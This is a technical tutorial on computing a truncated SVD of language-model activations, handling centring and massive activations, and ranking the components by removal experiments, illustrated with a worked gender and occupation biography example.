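# Decomposing language-model activations with SVD and ranking the components by removal

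## Activations, directions and concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a prediction, such as the next word or a label like "positive review". To make the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Training tunes the weights that produce these numbers to make good predictions, but nobody assigns the numbers meanings. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and which of them a given prediction depends on. One approach uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool from linear algebra, to reduce the numbers to a few dimensions, then removes those dimensions one at a time to measure how much performance on a task drops.

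### From a text to an activation matrix

A model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in "river bank" and in "savings bank". These intermediate numbers are called hidden activations. *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) studies gender bias in models whose vectors have 768 coordinates (the BERT family) or 512 (T5).

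A single text therefore yields one vector per token per layer, and an analyst has to choose which to use. *TaCo* uses the final layer and represents the whole text by one token's vector: a special classification token in BERT-type models, the end-of-text token in T5, and the first predicted token in models like Llama. In *Interpreto*, their software library for explaining language models, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) also recommend the classification token for classifiers, but they use every ordinary token for models that generate text. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that each point in the residual stream (the running vector to which successive layers add their output) gives a different set of activations, and mostly uses the set after the last layer.

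We stack the chosen vectors into the activation matrix $A$, which has one row per text or token and one column per coordinate. For example, if a model's vectors have 768 coordinates and we take one vector from each of 10,000 biographies, $A$ is a 10,000 by 768 matrix.

### The head

Choosing a layer also cuts the model in two. Write the whole model as

$$f(x) = c(h(x)),$$

where $h$ turns a text $x$ into its activations and $c$ turns the activations into a prediction. The part $c$ is the head. In a classifier cut at the last layer, the head is a small network that gives one number per label. In a model that generates text, it can be a single matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary: multiplying it by the activation vector gives every token a number, and the tokens with the highest numbers are the likeliest to come next. If the cut falls earlier, the head includes all the remaining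 layers.

(SVD works on any matrix, including that one. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the head's weights, which is a different analysis from decomposing activations, even though the algebra is the same.)

A researcher can also train a new head on existing activations. The *TaCo* models predict a person's occupation from a short biography, and Jourdan and colleagues train a second classifier on the same activations to predict the person's gender. Removal experiments take little compute with either head, because the researcher can edit the activations, rerun only the head, and compare the predictions before and after.

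### Why directions and not neurons

Researchers call a single coordinate of the activation vector a neuron. Neurons do not seem to correspond one-to-one with concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes superposition, in which neurons in a layer may each contribute to several distinct concepts.

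One idea can also be spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, two warm reviews have the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two harsh ones have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first neuron's values are 4 and 0 for the warm reviews and 1 and 0 for the harsh ones, so no threshold on it separates the two groups. The second neuron has the same problem. Adding each review's two values and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives about 2.8 for both warm reviews and about 0.7 for both harsh ones.

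That sum is a measurement along a direction. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 in the space of activations (here $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$), and the score of a text with activations $a$ is the dot product

$$a \cdot v = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_d v_d.$$

A neuron is a direction $v$ with a 1 in one entry and 0 in the others, so a search over directions also covers neurons.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines an interpretation as a function from a vector space spanned by quantities inside the model to one spanned by an unknown set of concepts that people understand. Its method uses only linear functions. The paper supports this choice by citing several earlier studies in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions, and it acknowledges that such a mapping will never cover every human concept.

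It is still an assumption that concepts correspond to single global directions. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) argues that searching for such directions misses concepts with a curved or many-dimensional structure. It instead models the activations as a collection of regions, each with its own centre and local directions of variation. On the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, this approach beat other unsupervised methods at locating concepts and steering the model's output. SVD returns only global directions, so its results are subject to the limitation the paper describes.

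### Decompose, score, interpret

The method has three steps, and it helps to keep apart what each can settle.

Decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the activations. SVD takes the table $A$ and returns directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for, and the analyst keeps the first $r$. Because this step doesn't use the head, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* that the vectors it finds may have little to do with the model's task. For example, the first direction could track the length of the text even if the head's output doesn't depend on length.

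Scoring tests whether a given prediction depends on a given direction. The analyst removes one dimension from the activations, runs the head and records the fall in performance. Each score is specific to a dimension and a task, and the same dimension can matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another. *TaCo* uses this difference by scoring every dimension once for occupation and once for gender, then deleting the ones that matter much more for gender.

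Interpreting a direction means working out what, if anything, a person would recognise in it. Someone (or another language model) looks at the texts that score highest along it and tries to name what they have in common.

Papers differ in how they divide and order the procedure. Fel and colleagues treat extraction and importance as the two steps that all concept-based methods share. Poché and colleagues count four steps, including splitting the model as a separate step, and they label concepts before measuring their importance. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023), a method for explaining text classifiers, measures importance before labelling to avoid confirmation bias, since the concepts that people find relevant are often not the ones the model uses. *TaCo* can erase dimensions without interpreting them.

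### Two meanings of "concept"

Nearly all of this literature uses the word "concept", and uses it for two different things.

Some papers use "concept" for whatever components a decomposition returns. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a concept as any dimension of the SVD of a particular table of words and contexts, and *TaCo* applies the word to the columns of one of its matrices. Under this usage, an SVD that keeps 20 dimensions always yields 20 concepts, even from a large table of random numbers.

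At other times, a concept is an idea that a person already has and can recognise in new cases. In Kim and colleagues' method, the user supplies a concept, such as "striped", "curly" or a gender, and defines it by collecting examples.

Some works use the word "concept" in both senses. Poché and colleagues define concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model", and add a demanding test in which a person simulates the model by predicting the active concepts from the input, and the output from the active concepts. But they also call every dimension of a fitted decomposition a "learned concept" before anyone has tried to interpret it. In their demonstration, they extracted 20 dimensions from the activations of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 100 news items, using a relative of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF, a decomposition that avoids negative numbers), and had a language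 model label them. Two dimensions were labelled "Country or region names", and three others were labelled "Abbreviations and initialisms", "Proper nouns and abbreviations" and "Abbreviations of proper nouns", so the 20 dimensions clearly represent fewer than 20 distinct ideas. They acknowledge that when a dimension makes no sense to people, the cause may be the model, the decomposition or the labelling, and that the field lacks ways to tell which.

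The ambiguity of "concept" makes removal results easy to misread. If concept 7 is a computed dimension, "removing concept 7 lowers accuracy by ten points" describes an experimental result. If it is an idea, such as gender, the same sentence is a claim about what the model relies on, which the experiment alone does not establish. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a single dimension may carry information about both gender and occupation. From here on, therefore, "component" means a dimension that the SVD returns, whether or not anyone can interpret it, and "concept" means an idea that a person can recognise in new texts.

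### Where the method comes from

Researchers applied SVD to language long before today's language models existed. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues wanted to improve document search. Matching words misses relevant documents because people use different words for the same thing. Two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. Deerwester and colleagues built a table of how often each term occurs in each document, decomposed it with SVD and kept about 100 components. In a toy example with nine titles and two components, the query "human computer interaction" retrieved all five relevant titles, including two that shared no indexed word with it.

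The paper calls these components "artificial concepts" and, in the same passage, declines to interpret them. It didn't need to, because it judged the method and chose the number of components by how well retrieval worked. The objection to global directions is about as old as the technique. The same paper treats the geometry as an approximation at best, because real relations between meanings involve local hierarchies and non-linear interactions.

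Kim and colleagues, working with image classifiers, start with a concept and then find a direction for it. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept (30 or so were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept activation vector. To test whether stripes matter for classifying zebras, they compute the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step along the "striped" vector raises the output for "zebra". A random set of pictures also produces a vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose results differ consistently from chance. The larger drawback is that the method can't reveal a model's reliance on a concept nobody thought to test.

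Unsupervised methods went after that gap. Fel and colleagues trace the line through image models: ACE (2019) clusters the activations of image fragments and uses the cluster centres as directions, while ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) factorise the activation matrix, chiefly with NMF. They show that all of these solve versions of one problem,

$$A \approx U V^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns of $V$ are a few directions, $U$ holds each example's coefficients on them, and the methods differ in the constraints they put on the two matrices. PCA, which is SVD after subtracting the average activation, belongs to the same family. Its constraint is that the directions be perpendicular.

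In 2023, Graziani and colleagues built a method for discovering concepts with SVD. They decomposed the activations of a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3 on 1% of its training images, choosing perpendicular vectors to keep the concepts as separable as possible. They ranked the components with gradients. A longer companion paper, *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), also measures importance by removing components inside the network. In one test, 30 people saw four image regions from one component and one from another, and picked the odd one out 88% of the time. This is decent evidence that the components are coherent, though the test covered only the top-ranked component for each of ten classes. Graziani and colleagues treat a component as a candidate concept until a person has confirmed it, because components are not guaranteed to be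 understandable.

*COCKATIEL* extended this work to text the same year, applying NMF to the last layer of sentiment classifiers and masking words to find out which ones drive a component. NMF requires non-negative activations, which limits the models it can be used on. In December 2023, *TaCo* used SVD on four language models, alongside PCA and a third decomposition, and kept 20 components. SVD also suits *TaCo* because its components are perpendicular, and Jourdan and colleagues want to remove one component without disturbing the rest. Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), presents *TaCo* as the explanation strategy of *COCKATIEL* turned into a tool against bias.

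Much of this has been available in the Interpreto package since December 2025. It offers 15 ways to learn components, including SVD, PCA, several kinds of NMF, sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, with few active at once) and plain neurons. The package cites Graziani's work and *TaCo* for SVD. It estimates importance with gradients, so anyone who wants to score components by removal has to write that code. Its public page, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, lists several metrics for the quality of a decomposition and one for the whole pipeline, but none yet for the labels or importance scores separately.

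Automatic labelling of components has become routine. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) samples 30 answers to a prompt, runs PCA on the activations of the next-to-last layer, keeps the top two components and has a language model name them. A language model will nearly always supply a name when asked, so a labelled component may not be a concept.

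## Computing a truncated SVD of hidden activations

Before running an SVD, an analyst chooses the texts, layer and token position used to build the activation matrix, whether to centre and rescale it, and how many components to keep. Each choice can change the resulting components, so two studies of the same model can produce quite different "concepts".

### Filling the table

With centring, SVD can only find ways in which the chosen texts differ. Fel and colleagues give the example of analysing only pictures of dogs. If every picture shows a dog's head, the head adds no variation and PCA may miss it, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Including several classes in the table avoids this problem for features that differ between the classes.

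Rare concepts are also at a disadvantage. A concept that shifts the activations by a fixed amount in a share $p$ of the texts adds variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 for a concept in half the texts and about 0.01 for one in 1% of them, so the rarer concept has to shift the activations about five times as far to add the same variance.

The layer can matter even more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the share of variance on the first component at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The share is 5% before the first layer, 93% by layer 3, 64% at the last layer and 6% after the final normalisation step. In untrained copies it stays around 4–5% throughout, so training produces the concentration.

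An analyst can represent each text by one chosen token, a separate row for every token, or an average over all its tokens, which is called pooling. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about AI harm, averages the final-layer vectors of every token in a prompt. An average draws on the whole text, but one extreme token can distort it. With a row per token, longer texts fill more rows and have more influence on the directions.

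### The decomposition

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and we run four short biographies through the model.

| Text | Subject | Activations | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman, nurse | (2.5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | woman, surgeon | (5.5, 1) | 5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | man, nurse | (−5.5, −1) | −5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | man, surgeon | (−2.5, −5) | −5 | −2.5 |

The activations form a 4 by 2 matrix $A$, and SVD writes it as a product of three matrices:

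$$A = U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. $\Sigma$ is diagonal and holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, which give the size of each component. $U$ has one row per text, and its $i$-th column holds the texts' scores on component $i$ divided by $\sigma_i$. Multiplying both sides by $V$ gives $AV = U\Sigma$, so the scores are the entries of $U\Sigma$.

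*Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) builds the directions one at a time. The first, $v_1$, is the unit vector $v$ that makes $Av$ longest. Each later direction does the same among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Since $Av$ lists every text's score along $v$, the first component is the direction with the largest sum of squared scores, and that sum is $\sigma_1^2$.

For the four biographies, $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Text 1 scores $2.5 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0.6 = 5$, and the four squared scores add up to 100, so $\sigma_1 = 10$. The only perpendicular direction left is $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, where the squared scores add up to 25 and $\sigma_2 = 5$. Each component's share of the variance is

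$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2},$$

which gives 80% and 20%.

Component 1 separates the women from the men, and component 2 separates the nurses from the surgeons. SVD was not given gender or occupation labels. Each component matches one idea because we picked the numbers that way, and components of real activations rarely match single ideas so closely. The signs are arbitrary, so flipping $v_1$ to $(-0.8, -0.6)$ and reversing the signs of its scores gives an equally valid decomposition.

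Papers arrange the factors differently. Jourdan and colleagues merge the last two factors into $W = \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ and write $A \approx UW$. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* puts the texts in columns instead of rows, so the directions are in $U$ rather than $V$.

### Truncation and the Eckart–Young theorem

Truncating means keeping the first $r$ components and dropping the rest:

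$$A_r = U_r \Sigma_r V_r^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank $r$ or less comes closer to $A$. If we measure the distance by adding up the squared differences between entries, the smallest possible error is

$$\lVert A - A_r \rVert_F^2 = \sigma_{r+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2.$$

In the example with $r = 1$, texts 1 and 2 both become (4, 3) and texts 3 and 4 both become (−4, −3). The squared error is $\sigma_2^2 = 25$, the smallest possible for a one-component table. The truncated table keeps 80% of the variance, but the nurse and the surgeon of each gender now have identical activations, so a head that predicts occupation from the table does no better than chance.

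The theorem covers only total squared error. It doesn't guarantee that truncation preserves the head's predictions, because a head can depend on a direction with little variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says of PCA that much of the information of interest depends on region or context, and that variance alone can't capture it. The review also notes that a model's features often correlate or overlap, whereas the method forces its directions to be perpendicular.

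The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt rows are activations the model could produce. Many layers end in ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can rebuild such a layer's output with negative values. The head then receives inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### Activations and weights

The factors mean something different in the SVD of a model's weights. A weight matrix $W$ maps an input vector $a$ to an output $Wa$, and its SVD shows which inputs the layer would amplify most if it received them. Agron applies such a matrix to every vector of length 1 in the plane, and the outputs trace an ellipse. The right singular vectors are the inputs that the matrix maps onto the ellipse's axes, and the singular values are the half-lengths of those axes. This SVD uses no text, so it changes only if the weights do.

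An activation matrix holds the activations that a particular set of texts produces. Its leading directions are those along which these activations vary most, whether or not the directions affect later layers.

The SVD of the activations and the SVD of a weight matrix that reads them can disagree completely. Suppose the head that predicts occupation computes $-0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ and predicts "nurse" when the result is positive. Its weight matrix is the single row (−0.6, 0.8), so its SVD has only one direction with a nonzero singular value, (−0.6, 0.8). The gender direction (0.8, 0.6) has no effect on this head, yet it comes first in the SVD of the activations, with 80% of the variance.

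### Centring

Each column of the example averages zero, which real activations usually don't do. To make the example more realistic, we can add 20 to every first coordinate, so the biographies become (22.5, 5), (25.5, 1), (14.5, −1) and (17.5, −5). The differences between them are unchanged, but an SVD of the new table gives $v_1 \approx (1, 0.02)$, which accounts for 97% of the sum of squares. This is almost the direction of the average activation, (20, 0), and all four biographies have large positive scores on it.

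The second direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is about (−0.02, 1). The texts now score about 4.5, 0.4, −1.3 and −5.4 on it. The women still score higher than the men, and the nurses tend to score higher than the surgeons, so the component mixes gender and occupation. Subtracting the column averages before the SVD restores the original table and its components.

Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, work out when the average takes over. Let $\bar a$ be the average of $n$ activation vectors, and let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_d$ be the largest and smallest singular values after centring. Rearranged, one of their bounds on the angle $\theta$ between the first uncentred direction and the average is

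$$\cos^2\theta \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar\sigma_1^2 - \bar\sigma_d^2}{n\,\lVert \bar a \rVert^2}.$$

For the shifted biographies, the right-hand side is $1 - 75/1600$, so the first direction is within 13 degrees of the average. The actual angle is about 1 degree.

Kim and You also discuss the folklore advice to skip centring, compute one extra component and discard the first. This works when the average is at right angles to all the variation, because the first component then captures the average and does not affect the others. It fails in the example because the remaining component is the mixed direction.

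Centring can also remove a direction that the texts share. Suppose we keep only texts 1 and 2, the two women, from the original table. Without centring, the first direction is (0.8, 0.6) and both texts score 5 on it. Centring moves everything the texts share into the average, so that direction disappears and only the occupation direction is left. An analyst who centres should therefore keep the average and add it back before running the head, which was trained on uncentred activations.

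Despite this, centring is the better default for finding what distinguishes texts, but it is easy to overlook. Kim and You note that tutorials often skip it or assume the data is already centred. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* describes its singular values as ranking directions by variance. That is only true if the table is centred, and the paper's formula has no centring step.

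### Massive activations and scaling

Subtracting the average isn't enough for many transformer language models, because a few of their activations are enormous. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the roughly 40,000 activations that a middle layer of the open model LLaMA2-7B produces for a short sentence. At most four stood out, and the largest was about 2,000, against a median of about 0.2. In this model, these outliers always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

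SVD works with squares, so a value 10,000 times larger than another counts 100 million times as much. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about a table with one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

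where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The inequality follows from the definition of $\sigma_1$. The sum of squared scores along the first token's own direction is exactly $M + \alpha R$, and the best direction can't do worse. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, its component holds at least 99% of the sum of squares.

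Centring removes an offset that every row shares, like the 20 in the example. If only one row in a hundred has the offset, centring removes just a hundredth of it from that row. Using the same token from every text only partly helps, because the offset still varies between texts. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Centring would remove the average, but the remaining standard deviation is still hundreds of times that of ordinary activations, which is around 0.5.

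When activations are averaged over a text's tokens, the effect of an extreme value on one token depends on the text's length. A value of 2,000 adds 40 to the average of a 50-token text, 20 to that of a 100-token text and 10 to that of a 200-token text. If the texts vary in length, the first component may largely measure length.

The share of variance concentrated in a single direction varies widely. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of most of their ten models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average and never more than 17%.

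A related problem comes from outlier dimensions, coordinates that are large on many tokens instead of a few. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found one in the last layer of XLNet that averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.1. Sun and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, none of which were coordinates of the massive activations.

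The variance of these values does not show whether the model needs them. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time in the last four layers of four models and found that the coordinates that dominated similarity between tokens were not the ones that most affected predictions. When Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their average values instead left accuracy unchanged, which suggests that they act as constants the model relies on and carry little information about the text.

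The simplest fix is to leave out the tokens responsible, but this works only for some models. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share of the variance after dropping the first token, and again after also dropping special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
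| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The result can also depend on the tokeniser's settings. If the beginning-of-sequence token is switched off in Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the first token leaves the share at 91%.

Filtering vectors by length doesn't require knowing where the extreme tokens are. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan dropped every vector more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and cut the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7. At layer 30, cutoffs of five and ten times the median worked, but a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing.

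Rescaling keeps every token. One option is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After Timkey and van Schijndel did this, similarities between activations agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. However, a coordinate that barely varies then counts as much as any other. Another option is to give every token's vector the same length. *OffQ* (2026), a paper on storing models with fewer bits per number, observes that this pulls the leading direction away from the outliers and towards ordinary tokens. This works against *OffQ*'s aim of isolating the outliers, but it helps anyone studying the other tokens. The analyst has to undo either kind of rescaling before passing edited activations to the head.

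Whitening also divides the scores on each component by that component's standard deviation. This can help sparse autoencoders, but it makes truncating the SVD pointless, because all components then have equal variance and can't be ranked by it to decide which to keep.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to compute the first component, subtract it, analyse what remains, and add the component back before the rest of the model runs. They designed it for sparse autoencoders, but it carries over directly to SVD, where it amounts to setting component 1 aside. This isn't always appropriate, since component 1 represents gender in the biographies. It makes sense to check which tokens score highest on component 1, and to set it aside only if a few content-free tokens account for nearly all of it.

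### Choosing r

Many analysts keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90% or 95%. The number required varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance at depths with very large activations, whereas models without such activations need hundreds.

A high share can also hide a poor fit. If the first component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the kept components together hold a share $k$, the part of the remaining variance that truncation discards is

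$$\frac{1-k}{1-w_1}.$$

When the first component's share is $w_1 = 0.97$, roughly the figure for GPT-2, keeping 99% of the total still loses a third of everything outside that component. It is safer to deal with massive activations before computing the shares.

Some studies set $r$ for other reasons. Jourdan and colleagues use 20 components to keep the later scoring manageable. *PluriHarms* uses 42 components, which explain 64% of the variance, to match the number of hand-defined features in a rival model. It also uses 119, which explain 95%, to estimate the best performance a linear prediction could achieve.

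For removal experiments, the head's performance is a more relevant test. The analyst rebuilds the activations from $r$ components, runs the unchanged head on them, and raises $r$ until performance is close to the original. The same $r$ has to work for every task under study. In the running example, a head that predicts gender would lose no performance with $r = 1$, but one that predicts occupation would fail. If performance is already poor after truncation, a ranking of the remaining components describes a model that truncation has damaged.

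Averages can still hide losses on individual texts. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same after truncation, using word vectors and the output vectors of sentence encoders (models that turn a sentence into one vector). For the encoder MiniLM, whose vectors have 384 coordinates, the average share was 72% with 256 components, 51% with 64 and 38% with 32. For word vectors cut from 200 coordinates to 32, the averages ranged from 26% to 48%, and the shares for individual words had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

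The effect of truncation depends on the task. Truncation changed few of a sentiment classifier's predictions (up to 7% for MiniLM). On SciFact, a test of searching scientific papers, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 0.03 with 128 components and by 0.19 with 32. Queries with few close neighbours lost the most, but this pattern did not reappear on a second search benchmark, NFCorpus.

One of the better predictors of which items keep their neighbours is easy to compute. It is the share of a centred activation's squared length that lies in the kept components:

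$$\frac{(a\cdot v_1)^2 + \dots + (a\cdot v_r)^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

In all eight settings that Loganathan and colleagues tested, items with a higher share kept more of their neighbours, after controlling for other properties such as word frequency. The partial correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.57. In the running example with $r = 1$, all four biographies have a share of 80%. A new biography at (−3, 4) would score 0 on component 1 and 5 on component 2, so its share would be 0. Listing the texts with the lowest shares is an easy way to see what a truncation has removed, and it may reveal a rare concept that the variance totals don't show.

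### Computing only the leading components

A full SVD is wasteful when only 20 components are needed. For 400,000 biographies, the complete $U$ would have 160 billion entries, of which the first 20 columns contain only 8 million.

The power method, which Agron derives from the same maximisation that defines $v_1$, finds the first direction by repeated multiplication. Start with almost any vector, multiply it by $A^{\mathsf T}A$, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. In the original example,

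$$A^{\mathsf T}A = \begin{pmatrix} 73 & 36 \\ 36 & 52 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting from (1, 0), the first three steps give about (0.90, 0.44), (0.83, 0.56) and (0.81, 0.59), approaching $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Each multiplication stretches the part along $v_1$ by $\sigma_1^2 = 100$ and the part along $v_2$ by $\sigma_2^2 = 25$, so the $v_2$ part shrinks fourfold relative to the $v_1$ part. Convergence is slower when the two singular values are closer together, and if they are equal, there is no single first direction. To get the next component, one subtracts the first from the table and repeats the process.

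Library routines use faster methods based on the same idea. Jourdan and colleagues use `svds` from the Python library SciPy, which estimates only the leading singular vectors. They compared it with four alternatives, including full decompositions from SciPy and PyTorch, and found its results the most robust on their data. Neither `svds` nor `TruncatedSVD` in the library scikit-learn centres the table, but scikit-learn's `PCA` does so automatically. Switching between `PCA` and either of the others without subtracting the average by hand can therefore change the components, as it did for the shifted biographies. `svds` may also return the singular values in any order, so the analyst should sort them before identifying the first component.

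## Scoring each component by removing it

SVD ranks components by variance without using the head, so an analyst needs the removal test to find out which ones a prediction depends on. The test's ranking can change with what the analyst puts in the component's place, whether they refit the head, and how they measure the difference.

### The removal operation

For a direction $v$ of length 1, removal replaces the activation vector $a$ with

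$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v.$$

Here $a\cdot v$ is the text's score and $(a\cdot v)v$ is the part of its activation that lies along $v$, so the edited vector scores zero on the component. Text 1 in the running example (woman, nurse) has the activation (2.5, 5) and scores 5 on component 1, the gender direction (0.8, 0.6). Removing that component gives

$$(2.5,\ 5) - 5\,(0.8,\ 0.6) = (-1.5,\ 2).$$

The edited vector still scores 2.5 on component 2 because the two directions are perpendicular. To remove several components, the analyst subtracts the part along each one, in any order.

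Directions from other methods can overlap, and then subtracting each text's original score along every direction removes the shared part more than once. To avoid this, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) converts several sparse-autoencoder directions into a perpendicular set that spans the same space before removing them from a sentence's vector. SVD directions are already perpendicular, so they don't need this step.

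The example also needs a head. The occupation head used earlier ignored gender completely, so here is one that leans on it slightly: $w = (-0.44, 0.92)$. It computes the logit $w \cdot a$, a raw score that the logistic function turns into a probability, and it predicts "nurse" when the logit is positive. Since $w\cdot v_1 = 0.2$ and $w \cdot v_2 = 1$, a text with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ gets the logit

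$$y = 0.2\,s_1 + s_2.$$

The four biographies get 3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −3.5, which are all correct.

### What goes in the component's place

The formula above sets the score to zero. The main alternative is to set it to its average $\bar s$ over many texts:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v - \bar s)\,v.$$

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, replaces a component of a language model's final hidden state with its average over a separate set of 512 documents. This removes only the differences between texts in that component and leaves its usual amount in place.

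On centred activations, setting a component's score to zero is the same as setting it to its average. Without centring, the two can give very different results. Suppose every first coordinate is 20 higher, as in the earlier discussion of centring, and the head has a constant term that keeps its predictions the same. The average score on the gender direction is now 16. Setting the score to zero lowers every logit by $0.2 \times 16 = 3.2$ in addition to the intended change, and both nurses are misclassified as surgeons. Setting it to 16 leaves all four predictions correct. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from the replacement value and have little to do with what the component encodes.

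After truncation, the analyst also has to decide what to do with the remainder, the part of each activation that lies outside the $r$ kept components. Applying the removal formula to the original activation keeps the remainder. Deleting a column from the truncated reconstruction drops it:

$$a' = \sum_{j \le r,\ j \ne i} (a\cdot v_j)\,v_j.$$

In *TaCo*, Jourdan and colleagues delete the chosen columns of $U$ and the matching rows of $W$, then multiply the remaining matrices. With 20 components and 768 coordinates, this also discards the other 748 directions.

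If the remainder has been discarded, the fair baseline is the truncated reconstruction, not the original activations. In the running example with $r = 1$, truncation alone removes component 2 and cuts accuracy to 50%. Removing component 1 as well puts every text at (0, 0), where accuracy is at chance, which is still 50%. Measured against the original activations, removing component 1 appears to lower accuracy by 50 points, but truncation had already caused that entire drop.

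Keeping the remainder is the better default for studying what an existing model uses, because only the component under test changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar principle into a model's architecture. The model splits each token's hidden state into contributions from known concepts, contributions from unknown concepts and a residual, then passes their sum to the output head, so each part's contribution to the output is exact. Dropping the remainder makes more sense when the aim is to destroy information, as in *TaCo*, because the remainder could contain some of what the analyst wants to erase.

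### Four measures, four answers

Removing component 1 from the biographies changes the logits to 2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and −2.5. Removing component 2 changes them to 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the head misclassifies the woman surgeon and the man nurse. The table compares four ways to score the components. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct answer, averaged over the texts. It is 0.116 before any component is removed. A later subsection derives the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a component when all the components are randomly scaled down.

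| | Component 1 (gender) | Component 2 (occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy after removal | 100% | 50% |
| Log loss after removal | 0.079 | 0.813 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Component 1 ranks first by variance, and component 2 ranks first by the other measures. Those other measures still give different results for component 1. Removing it leaves accuracy unchanged and lowers the log loss, while its Sobol index shows a modest influence. With more components, these differences change the ranking. A third component with no effect on the head's output would tie with component 1 on accuracy, rank above it on log loss (because removing the third component would leave the loss unchanged rather than lower it) and rank below it on the Sobol index.

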